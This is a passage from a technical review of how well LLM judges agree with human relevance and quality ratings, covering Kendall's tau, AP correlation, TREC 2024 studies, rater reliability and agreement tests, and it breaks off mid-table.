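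That comparison depends on the collection. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had new assessors relabel part of a 2019 TREC collection and got a tau of 0.897. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), which covers searches across languages, a second assessor's labels gave a tau of 0.829 for Chinese and 0.650 for another language. Only 28 topics were available for all languages together, so much of the shortfall may be noise. Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, warned that such thresholds are less reliable than researchers assumed.

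### LLM labels at TREC 2024

Microsoft's search engine Bing has used LLM labels since late 2022. *UMBRELA* (2024) presents an open-source reproduction of Bing's method. Its prompt contains the query, a passage and the four grades, and asks the model to grade the passage after considering what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage fits and how trustworthy it is. On five older TREC collections, the model matched the human label for about 75% of the passages that people had graded non-relevant, but for only 50% of those graded 1, 30% of those graded 2 and 45% of those graded 3.

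Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, during TREC 2024. The test covered 77 runs from 19 teams and 301 topics, which the organisers had collected from recent Bing searches so that the model could not have seen labels for them. NIST's assessors labelled 27 of the topics without the model's help. The first column of figures compares the runs' average scores over these 27 topics, and the second is the average of the taus for each topic.

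| Score | Tau, averaged runs | Tau, single topics |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Share of relevant passages in the first 100 | 0.929 | 0.829 |

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels can replace human ones for ranking runs. They also found no obvious benefit from two methods that reduced assessors' work by showing them only the passages UMBRELA had not rejected, one with its grades and one without.

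Most of the agreement on nDCG@20 comes from averaging over topics. On a single topic, UMBRELA ordered only about 78% of pairs of runs as the assessor did, and when runs were averaged over random samples of nine topics, tau fell to 0.768. UMBRELA was also more lenient than the assessors. It gave the top grade to 384 passages that they had graded one level lower, while both gave the top grade to only 263. No second person labelled the 27 topics, so it is unknown whether another assessor would have reached a tau above 0.890.

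Later studies also found modest agreement on labels and high agreement on rankings. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that five groups submitted 36 sets of automatic labels, and that the best sets agreed with the human labels on only 30% to 34% of items. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) found that asking a model which of two documents is more relevant reproduces human labels best, while UMBRELA's grades are the best or second best at reproducing the ranking of systems. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports taus of 0.90 to 0.93 with 16 systems and two collections in Brazilian Portuguese.

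### A swap at the top and a swap at the bottom

Sixteen systems form 120 pairs, so a tau of 0.90 means six pairs are reversed. Four systems also form six pairs, so a judge could rank the four best systems in reverse order, get everything else right and still reach 0.90. With the 77 runs of TREC 2024, it could reverse the order of the best 17 and get 0.907.

Yilmaz and colleagues propose a coefficient that gives more weight to the top, called AP correlation after average precision, a standard score for search results. For each system in the judge's ranking except the first, it asks what share of the systems above it belong there. If C(i) is the number of systems above rank i that the human ranking also places above the system at rank i, then for N systems

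AP correlation = (2 / (N − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1

where the sum runs from i = 2 to N. Like tau, it ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a judge ranks ten systems as people do, except that it swaps two neighbours. One of the 45 pairs is reversed, so tau is (44 − 1)/45 = 0.956 wherever the swap occurs, but AP correlation depends on its position. If the judge swaps the two best systems, the only system above the one it puts second does not belong there, so C(2)/1 is 0. The other eight shares are 1, and the coefficient is (2/9) × 8 − 1 = 0.78. If the judge swaps the two worst, eight of the nine systems above the last one belong there. The shares then sum to 8 + 8/9, which gives a coefficient of 0.98.

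| Systems swapped | Tau | AP correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 0.956 | 0.778 |
| 5th and 6th | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| 9th and 10th | 0.956 | 0.975 |

When errors are spread evenly over the ranking, tau and AP correlation are equal on average, so an AP correlation well below tau indicates that the errors are concentrated at the top. The judge that reverses the best 17 of 77 runs has a tau of 0.907 but an AP correlation of 0.58. If it reversed the worst 17 instead, tau would be the same, but AP correlation would be 0.95.

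This happened in practice before LLM judges existed. Yilmaz and colleagues re-examined a proposal to save labelling costs by using only the relevant documents that one human-assisted search had found. For one such search at TREC 7, the resulting ranking had a tau of 0.954 with the official one, well above the conventional threshold, but its top system was 11th in the official ranking. The AP correlation was lower, at 0.864.

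Even random labels can produce a moderate tau. In 2001 Soboroff and two colleagues marked random documents from the pool as relevant, and the best systems looked like the worst. Ferro still puts the tau for random labels at about 0.4 to 0.5. Many systems find the same relevant documents, so a random draw from the pool favors systems that return what most others return. This gives low scores to bad systems, but also to excellent ones that find documents the others miss. A tau of 0.5 is therefore poor for an LLM judge of search results, even though it means that 75% of pairs are in the right order.

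AP correlation can't handle ties, and its value changes if you swap the judge's ranking with the human one. Ferro notes that it also has no accepted threshold. Upadhyay and colleagues report only tau.

### The best systems at TREC 2024

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) compared the TREC 2024 rankings produced by UMBRELA's labels and by human labels. Tau was about 0.85 among the 60 best of the 75 runs that they count, but 0.51 among the 20 best by human labels. The top run by UMBRELA's labels was fifth by human labels, and the top run by human labels was sixth by UMBRELA's.

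As with closely matched chatbots, some of this drop would occur with any judge. Clarke and Dietz also concede that, with only 27 topics, noise may contribute. The approximate interval for a tau of 0.51 among 20 runs is 0.23 to 0.71. Even so, the errors are concentrated among the best runs, where they do most harm. A tau of 0.89 over 75 runs implies about 150 reversed pairs. Roughly 47 of these are among the best 20 runs, though pairs within that group make up only 7% of all pairs. Researchers who reuse a test collection generally want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones, so they need the top runs to be ranked correctly.

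Human assessors can disagree about the best systems too. *NormasTCU* (2026), which introduces one of the two Brazilian collections, compared several LLM judges with human annotators. When it scored systems by the share of relevant documents in their first ten results, the LLM judges' taus were between 0.79 and 0.87, and some judges made several swaps among the top four systems. The human annotators generally did better, but one moved the third-place system down to ninth. The paper notes that about 50 queries are too few for stable rankings with this score.

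### When the judge is also part of the search engine

One run at TREC 2024 ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels. Clarke and Dietz explain that a team from the University of Waterloo had designed it to exploit the LLM judge. The team collected the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs to decide the final order. UMBRELA used the same model with a different prompt.

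Search engines often work in two stages. A fast program finds candidate documents, and a slower model, the re-ranker, puts the best of them in order. An LLM that grades relevance can serve as the re-ranker or as the judge that labels documents. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) does the reverse of what the Waterloo team did and turns existing re-rankers into judges, which it validates by tau on five TREC collections. If the same model both re-ranks and judges, the evaluation is circular, because the system ranks highest the documents that the judge will call relevant, including those the model is wrong about.

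An invented example shows why a tau computed on earlier systems does not reveal this problem. For one query, people consider documents 1, 2, 3 and 4 relevant, while an LLM judge accepts 1, 2, 3 and 5. Systems S, T and U do not use the LLM. A developer later builds system V, which uses it as a re-ranker.

| System | First four results | Relevant according to people | Relevant according to the LLM |
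|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 75% |
| T | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 50% | 50% |
| U | 1, 6, 7, 8 | 25% | 25% |
| V | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 75% | 100% |

On the first three systems, the LLM judge has a tau of 1. Its mistake about document 5 doesn't affect this result because none of these systems returns that document. When V is added, the judge ranks the wrong system first, even though its labels are unchanged. Averaging over more queries would not help, because V gains from the judge's mistakes on every query.

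Tau can stay high even when such a system is in the sample. Lifting one run from 28th to fifth place reverses at least 23 pairs, and 23 reversals lower tau by less than 0.02 when there are 75 runs. The sample that produced the tau of 0.89 included the Waterloo run.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did this. They re-ranked all the submitted runs using UMBRELA's labels, then scored the results once with the same labels and once with human labels.

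| Best runs by human labels | Tau, runs as submitted | Tau, all runs re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Twelve of the re-ranked runs had a near-perfect nDCG, above 0.95, by UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels. These inflated scores are stronger evidence than the taus. Sharing a re-ranker makes the runs more alike, which would lower tau in any case. A random ordering of five systems would also have a tau of −0.40 or worse about a quarter of the time. The simulation is an extreme case, too, because each system used the same labels later used to score it.

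Re-ranking with UMBRELA did improve the runs by human standards. A second Waterloo run, which only re-ranked the organisers' baseline with an LLM, rose from ninth to fourth place by human labels and from seventh to third by UMBRELA's. An LLM judge is therefore often right to prefer systems that use an LLM, but one cannot tell from its labels how much better those systems are. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* reports that LLM judges severely underestimate systems that do not use an LLM. It also found that the judge that best ranked strong systems missed some statistically significant differences between them.

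### A ceiling on what labels can measure

Soboroff objects to LLM labels even when nobody exploits them. A system gets a perfect score by returning exactly the documents that the LLM labelled relevant. If a better system finds a relevant document that the LLM rejected, its score goes down. The labels therefore can't show that a system is better than the model that produced them, and a more capable model released a year later may score lower than that model.

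Soboroff accepts that human labels also set a ceiling, but thinks human performance is the right ideal for a tool that people use. Current search systems may already be close to that ceiling. Parry and colleagues scored their human annotators as if they were search systems, and estimated that the highest meaningful nDCG@10 on the 2019 collection is about 0.81. The leading systems reach 0.78 to 0.80. Some LLM-based systems also ranked much lower under the new human labels, which suggests that developers had fitted them to the old ones. Circularity can therefore arise with human labels too, though more slowly, because a developer can't make a human assessor part of the search engine.

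Upadhyay and colleagues, including Soboroff, answer the objection by letting "empirical analyses have the last word". Their data support LLM labels for the systems of 2024, few of which contained an LLM judge, but cannot show whether the same holds for later systems.

Although it advises against fully automatic labels, *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) offers two other replies. The labelling model might be too expensive to run inside a search engine, or it might have information that the search engine lacks. Faggioli and colleagues acknowledge that the first reply fails once an engine uses the model to re-rank only a few documents per query. Soboroff accepts the second only if the judge has learned from human labels for the test topics and the competing systems have not seen those labels. This preserves the judge's advantage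 but requires people to label part of every new collection.

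## When human raters disagree or rate the wrong thing

Replacing one human assessor with another can reorder search systems about as much as replacing people with an LLM judge, so part of the gap between a judge and its human standard comes from disagreement among humans. When that disagreement is random, it limits how well any judge can correlate with the ratings and makes good judges look worse than they are. Raters can also agree on something that has little to do with the purpose of the evaluation, in which case the correlation overstates the quality of a judge that shares their mistake.

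### The ceiling that rater noise sets

Suppose every answer has a true quality, and a rater's score is that quality plus a random error. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from true quality. If the scores have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.64, true quality has a variance of 0.64 and the errors have a variance of 0.36. A perfect judge returns the true quality every time. Its covariance with the human scores is 0.64, because the errors are unrelated to quality, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives Pearson's correlation:

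r = 0.64 / (√0.64 × √1) = 0.8

A judge's correlation with a human rater can't exceed the square root of the rater's reliability unless the judge shares the rater's errors. If two equally reliable raters correlate with each other at 0.64, a judge can correlate with each of them at up to 0.8, so it can agree with each rater better than the raters agree with each other.

Averaging several raters cancels some of the errors and raises the ceiling.

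| Raters averaged | Reliability | Highest Pearson correlation | Approximate tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

Noise also lowers tau, because it swaps the order of answers of similar quality, but there is no equally simple formula for the loss. It depends on how closely the answers are spaced and how many ratings tie. The last column gives a rough estimate of tau, using the conversion for normally distributed scores. By this estimate, a judge that makes no mistakes would get a tau of about 0.59 against a single rater of this quality.

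Real ratings show the same effect. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared G-Eval's coherence scores for the SummEval summaries with expert ratings. Tau was 0.47 against the median of the three experts but 0.38 against one expert. For a judge based on Mistral Large, the same change lowered tau from 0.49 to 0.42.

Researchers who know the reliability can use it to correct a Pearson correlation. A judge that correlates at 0.60 with the single rater above would correlate at 0.60/0.8 = 0.75 with error-free scores. This corrects only for random errors. If all the raters overrate long answers, that consistent bias contributes to the reliability just as real differences in quality do.

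### JUDGE-BENCH: 20 datasets, 11 models

Noise in the human ratings does not explain most of the variation in how well LLM judges agree with people. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items, and had 11 models of the time rate them. Where possible, they prompted the models with the human raters' instructions. For datasets with several raters, they also calculated how well one rater's scores matched the raters' combined score. The table gives Spearman correlations for some of the graded datasets.

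| Dataset | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe generation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Dialogue (Dailydialog) | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Translation, English–German, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Dialogue (Topical Chat) | 0.26 | 0.56 |

The human figure is the score of a single noisy rater, so a judge with less noise can beat it, as the perfect judge beat the second rater in the example. GPT-4o exceeds it on recipes, although Bavaresco and colleagues call it an upper bound. The figure is still useful for comparison. On Topical Chat, individual raters match the group fairly well and GPT-4o doesn't, so noise in the human ratings can't be the main reason for GPT-4o's low correlation.

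Judges that do well on one task can fail on a similar one. Mixtral-8x22B's kappa with human raters was 0.72 on a test of whether answers follow instructions, but only 0.20 on an adversarial version of the test. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 to 0.58. No model was best on every rated quality, and asking the models to reason first did not reliably help.

Agreement was lowest on toxicity and safety. On DICES-990, a dataset of conversations rated for safety, GPT-4o's kappa was −0.24, meaning it agreed with people less often than expected by chance. Bavaresco and colleagues partly blame the models' guardrails, since many models refused to give a rating and the researchers replaced unusable replies with random ones. But random replies pull kappa towards zero, so they don't explain a negative value. The six models with the fewest unusable replies all had negative values on this dataset, so either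 they differ systematically from the raters about what is unsafe or the labels were matched incorrectly.

Correlation also depends on who does the rating. On graded datasets, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up, though they did not test this. If they are right, a developer could raise a judge's correlation by hiring less qualified raters. All the models also agreed more with people on human-written text than on machine-generated text, which is what LLM judges mostly assess.

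### Clear items and disputed items

A single agreement figure mixes items on which all raters agree with items on which they don't. Elangovan and colleagues separated the two. In one of their datasets, MNLI, five people labeled each of about 10,000 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The table compares Krippendorff's alpha among the people with alpha between the judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, and the majority human label.

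| Sentence pairs | Share of pairs | Alpha among humans | Alpha, judge and majority | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

The judge falls well short of human agreement on the clear items and exceeds it only on the disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues therefore call its apparent equality with a human rater in the top row an illusion.

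The comparison within each row is partly an artefact, because sorting items by human agreement guarantees an alpha of 1.00 in one group and near zero in another, whatever the judge does. The judge's figures are more informative on their own. Where five people independently chose the same label, the judge chose a different one on 11% of items, and on 20% in SNLI, a similar dataset. A sixth person would sometimes have disagreed too, but these are the cases where the judge is most likely to be wrong, and the overall alpha of 0.72 doesn't show them.

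Disputed items can make a useless judge look good. When two people answer yes/no questions, their agreement on the items they dispute is 0%. A coin toss must match one of the two each time, so it agrees with each of them on about half of those items. Elangovan and colleagues simulated this with random labels and found that the random rater's apparent advantage disappeared as the share of clear items grew.

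Their first remedy is to report agreement separately for clear and disputed items. For relevance on SummEval, G-Eval's overall tau with the experts' median is 0.47. It is 0.63 on summaries that all three experts rated the same and 0.38 on those that received three different ratings. On the disputed summaries, which judge does better depends on the standard used. Mistral Large scores higher than Claude 3 Sonnet against the median (0.40 to 0.35) but lower against a single expert (0.17 to 0.20).

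They also propose a statistic for ratings that depend on taste, where one correct rating may not exist. Binned Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the spread of the judge's ratings with the spread of the human ones:

1. Sort the items into bins by their median human rating.
2. In each bin, work out how often people gave each rating (P) and how often the judge did (J), using all the individual ratings.
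3. Let Q be the average of P and J. The divergence for the bin is the average of Σ P log₂(P/Q) and Σ J log₂(J/Q), where each sum runs over the possible ratings.
4. Average the divergences, weighting each bin by its number of items.

The result is 0 if the two spreads are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose that, in the bin with a median of 4, a quarter of the human ratings are 3, half are 4 and a quarter are 5. A judge that always answers 4, the median, gets a divergence of 0.31. A judge that answers 3, 4 and 5 in the human proportions gets 0, even if it assigns them at random within the bin. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic can miss errors on single items and intend it to supplement correlations.

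Finally, they recommend plotting the two distributions for each bin, which can show a kind of error that tau can't. In their plot for coherence, Mistral Large never gives a 1 and hardly ever gives a 5, while more than 24% of the summaries have a median human rating of 5.

### Items with two defensible ratings

Raters sometimes disagree because an item is ambiguous, not because their ratings are noisy. A joke may be toxic in one setting and harmless in another, so a careful rater may find both answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that the usual procedure handles such items badly because it forces every rater to pick one answer. They compare this forced choice with a response set, in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

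Suppose 100 people rate each of two comments. Raters who find both answers reasonable but have to choose one pick the answer more favorable to the comment.

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 30 | 30 |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 30 | 70 |
| Both are reasonable | 40 | 0 |
| Choose "toxic" if forced | 30 | 30 |
| Accept "toxic" as an answer | 70 | 30 |

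Forced choice gives the same result for both comments, and the majority label is "not toxic" each time. A judge that calls the first comment toxic counts as wrong, although 70 of the 100 raters would accept its answer. If f is the probability that a rater who finds both answers reasonable picks "toxic", then

P(picks "toxic") = P(only "toxic" is reasonable) + f × P(both are reasonable)

In the example, f is 0. If f were 1, 70 people would pick "toxic" for the first comment, even though no one's beliefs would have changed. Guerdan and colleagues' full model also allows for lapses of attention.

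The problem becomes serious when people and judges settle ambiguous cases differently. Forced-choice agreement is then higher for the judge that breaks ties as people do, even if another judge assesses the items better. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models on a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity. The judge chosen by standard validation performed up to 34% worse than the one chosen by methods that allow for several reasonable answers. They measured how well the judges filtered out toxic text and estimated how common it is, which are the tasks developers use such judges for.

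The loss presumably depends on how many items are ambiguous. A fairly easy fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. On a yes/no question, this records the same information as a response set.

### Judge's Verdict and "super-consistent" judges

If a judge can't agree perfectly with people, researchers can instead check whether it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) did this for 54 models in *Judge's Verdict*. Three trained annotators scored 1,994 answers from question-answering systems against reference answers, giving 1 for a full answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a failure. Each model did the same task, and the researchers selected judges in two steps.

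The first step requires a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average, and 36 judges passed. The second uses Cohen's kappa, which also penalises constant harshness, and compares the judge's average kappa with the three annotators to the kappas between the annotators themselves:

z = (judge's kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1 and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the 36 judges, 27 passed both steps, 23 as human-like and four as super-consistent. GPT-4o was among the nine that failed the second step, with a correlation of 0.818, a kappa of 0.728 and a z of −1.55.

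Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough to select a judge. The general point is sound, but the second step was unnecessary for their own results. All the judges with a correlation of 0.826 or more passed it, and all those with 0.823 or less failed, so a stricter correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same 27 models. Their example of the danger, a judge with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45, is hypothetical.

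The super-consistent label is also fragile. Three annotators form three pairs, so the standard deviation in the formula is calculated from only three numbers. If the limit were 1.5 instead of 1, none of the four judges would be super-consistent. The published z-scores don't fit the stated human average of 0.801, since a judge with a kappa of 0.780 has a z-score of almost exactly zero. The four judges exceed that average by only 0.003 to 0.012.

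Han and colleagues offer two explanations for judges that agree with people more than people agree with each other. Such a judge may filter out individual raters' mistakes, or may follow the majority view and miss subtleties on which people legitimately differ. The perfect judge in the reliability example would be super-consistent, since it correlates at 0.8 with raters who correlate with each other at 0.64. But a judge that had learned only the raters' shared prejudices could also be super-consistent, so agreement figures cannot distinguish the two. Han and colleagues propose testing the judges on items whose correct answers are beyond doubt.

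### The alternative annotator test

Neither a correlation nor a z-score determines whether a researcher should replace a human rater with a judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes or no answer by testing whether the judge represents a group of raters as well as a member of the group does.

1. At least three people and the judge rate the same sample, typically of 50 to 100 items.
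2. Leave out one rater. For each item, measure how close the judge is to the remaining raters, and how close the left-out rater is to them.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out rater, and the share on which the left-out rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the judge. It is 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are trained and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
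5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The next table shows the second and third steps for invented ratings from 1 to 5, with rater A left out. Distance is the root mean square difference from the ratings of B and C.

| Item | A | B | C | Judge | Judge's distance | A's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
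| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2.55 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The judge is at least as close as A on three of the four items (0.75), and A is at least as close as the judge on two (0.5). With more items, a lead like this would count as a win over A.

Because of the allowance, a judge can pass and still be somewhat worse than the people it replaces. With expert raters, its share may be almost 0.2 below theirs. Calderon and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the judge is much cheaper.

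They tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. On SummEval, no model passed without examples in the prompt, but two passed with four examples. Most models passed on the coherence and relevance dimensions but failed on consistency and fluency.

Calderon and colleagues compare judges by averaging the shares from the third step over all raters. On most datasets, this ranks judges much as accuracy or correlation does, but on SummEval, Mistral 7B had the highest average share (0.62) and the lowest Pearson correlation (0.12), while GPT-4o had a share of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.54. They attribute this partly to an imbalance in the ratings. When most summaries get top marks for a quality, a judge that gives top marks to nearly everything will often be as close to the other raters as the left-out expert is, even if it can't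 tell good summaries from bad ones.

The test is also harder to pass when raters disagree strongly, because it is then unclear who represents the group. It needs enough ratings from each identified person, which crowdsourced datasets often lack. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. If alpha among the humans is 0.60, for example, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must stay above 0.56.

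Omar and colleagues applied this test to 18 models and 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) when each judge could use its best prompt. The 47% is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best prompts using the same items on which they tested the judges. The outcome depended mostly on the dataset. Every judge passed on one set of restaurant reviews. On a dataset about loneliness, where alpha among the humans was 0.90, swapping in the best judge's ratings lowered it to 0.61.

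Passing the test means little when the human raters hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when alpha among the raters was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

A judge can also represent the average rater while misrepresenting a minority. On DICES-350, another dataset of conversations rated for safety, four judges passed the test when the researchers used ratings from all raters. When they ran the test separately within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

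### Lesson ratings and what pupils learned

The goal of all these methods is agreement with human raters. In most fields nobody can check whether the raters are right, but in schools researchers can compare ratings of a lesson with how much the pupils learned. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) uses data from a study of about 350 fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics teachers in four US school districts. Trained experts scored videos of the lessons on standard scales, such as how well the teacher manages behaviour or corrects pupils' mistakes. The data also include value-added scores, which estimate how much more a teacher's pupils improved over the year than similar pupils would be expected to.

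Hardy and Kim gave 16 language models transcripts of the same lessons and had them rate seven aspects of the teaching, using several prompts. For each model and aspect, they computed tau between the model's ratings and the experts' ratings, and between the model's ratings and the pupils' gains.

Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' did not predict the pupils' gains any better. In many cases their ratings were more negatively related to the gains, so they tended to give higher ratings to the lessons of teachers whose pupils learned less. Some smaller or older models did slightly better on gains and worse on expert agreement. Hardy and Kim suspect that these models were not applying the rubric and were responding to superficial features of the transcripts that happened to go with higher gains.

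Combining models did not help. The models' ratings correlated more with each other than with the experts', which suggests that they rate transcripts by similar criteria for good teaching. Keeping only the lessons on which three models agreed often further lowered tau with pupils' gains, as did giving more weight to models that score well on tests of teaching knowledge. Reasoning models were no better than ordinary ones. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only about 15% of the variation in the errors, so looking for a better prompt would not have solved the problem.

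This can happen even if the experts' ratings themselves correlate with higher gains, because correlation isn't transitive. Here is an invented example with four lessons, ranked from 1 (best) to 4.

| Lesson | Pupils' gains | Experts | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The experts' ratings have a tau of 0.33 with both the gains and the judge's ratings, but tau between the judge's ratings and the gains is −0.33. The judge makes the same mistake as the experts about lesson C and another about lesson D.

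For Pearson's correlation, the possible range can be calculated. If the judge correlates with the experts at a, and the experts correlate with the outcome at b, the judge's correlation with the outcome lies within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a judge correlates with expert ratings at 0.5, and those ratings correlate with the outcome at 0.3, the judge's correlation with the outcome could be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.98. If the ratings' correlation with the outcome stays at 0.3, the judge would have to correlate with the experts at more than 0.95 to guarantee a positive correlation with the outcome. A judge's agreement with people is weaker evidence about the outcome when human ratings are less closely linked to it.

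The study's value-added scores are noisy and describe a teacher's whole year, while each model saw part of one lesson. The models read transcripts, whereas the experts watched videos and could see things that nobody said aloud. As in the reliability example, noise in the gains would push every tau towards zero. It would not systematically make the models that agree best with experts do worse on gains, though in a limited sample such a pattern could partly be chance. Hardy and Kim report that the result held when they adjusted for possible confounding factors. All the lessons come from one dataset, and they know of only one other that links classroom interactions to both expert ratings and learning gains.

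### The case for human ratings

Many qualities, such as whether a summary reads well or a reply is polite, depend on what people think, so human judgement is the only possible standard for them. Omar and colleagues point out that judging these qualities differs from checking whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Raters who agree well above chance are at least responding to something they all perceive.

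People also tend to be right when researchers can check their answers. Omar and colleagues included one dataset with known answers, CIFAR-10H, in which people identify the object in a small photograph. Human raters were correct 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate, and eight of them passed the test of agreement with people. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Agreement with people was therefore an excellent guide to accuracy on this task. However, naming objects in photographs is much easier than recognising good teaching, and the test would miss any error that people and models share.

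Even where an outcome exists, it can be a poor replacement for ratings. Pupils' gains take a year to appear, depend on much besides the teacher and don't show which part of a lesson worked. An expert's score for how a teacher corrects mistakes is available the same day, and the teacher can use it to see what to change. Test scores can also fail to measure things schools care about, such as whether pupils feel safe in class.

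Bavaresco and colleagues warn that LLM judges and people may agree only because they have similar biases, and suggest that researchers sometimes need to validate the human raters too. Hardy and Kim did this for two of the teaching scales by computing tau between the experts' scores and the pupils' gains. A developer with any outcome data can do the same on a small sample before using the ratings to validate a judge.

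## Yes/no rubrics: when several coefficients are the same number

Raters who mark an answer out of five may disagree simply because they understand a 3 differently. Many developers now split quality into separate criteria and have the judge mark each one as met or unmet. One criterion might be whether a chatbot's reply to a distressed user suggests professional help. Rao and Callison-Burch show that on these met/unmet marks, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number, so reporting more than one of them adds no information.

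### Five names for one number

Suppose a person and a judge each mark the same 100 criteria.

| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: met | a = 40 | b = 20 | 60 |
| Human: unmet | c = 0 | d = 40 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Phi is Pearson's correlation for two yes/no variables. If met counts as 1 and unmet as 0, Pearson's formula becomes

phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

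which gives 1,600/2,400 = 0.667 for this table. B. W. Matthews used the same formula in 1975 to assess predictions of protein structure, so it also bears that name.

For Spearman's correlation, all the met criteria share one rank and all the unmet criteria share another. Replacing two scores with two ranks changes only the unit and the zero point, so the result is the same as Pearson's.

For tau-b, one has to count pairs of criteria:

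1. A concordant pair joins a criterion that both mark as met with one that both mark as unmet, so C = ad = 1,600.
2. A discordant pair joins a criterion that only the human marks as met with one that only the judge marks as met, so D = bc = 0.
3. The human marks differ in (a + b)(c + d) = 2,400 pairs. These are the pairs that the human does not tie, or C + D + Tj.
4. The judge's marks differ in (a + c)(b + d) = 2,400 pairs, or C + D + Th.

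Putting these counts into the formula for tau-b gives

tau-b = (ad − bc) / √((a + c)(b + d)(a + b)(c + d))

which is phi. Tau-a does not coincide with the others, because it divides by all 4,950 pairs and comes out at 0.32.

A tau from yes/no verdicts is therefore not comparable with a tau from graded scores. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.667 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.87, whereas with yes/no verdicts both are 0.667. The coefficients differ again when the verdicts are added up into a score, such as seven criteria met out of ten. In Rao and Callison-Burch's audit of 24 papers, those that report several correlations mostly do so for graded scores, so the double counting may be fairly rare in practice.

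Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which can both measure agreement among more than two judges, are also nearly equal on yes/no data when there are many verdicts. They differ only by (1 − kappa) divided by the total number of verdicts, which is less than 0.001 with three judges and 500 criteria.

### Strict and lenient judges

The judge in the table is strict. It rejects 20 criteria that the human accepts and never makes the opposite mistake. A lenient judge might instead accept 20 criteria that the human rejects, so that b is 0 and c is 20.

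| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
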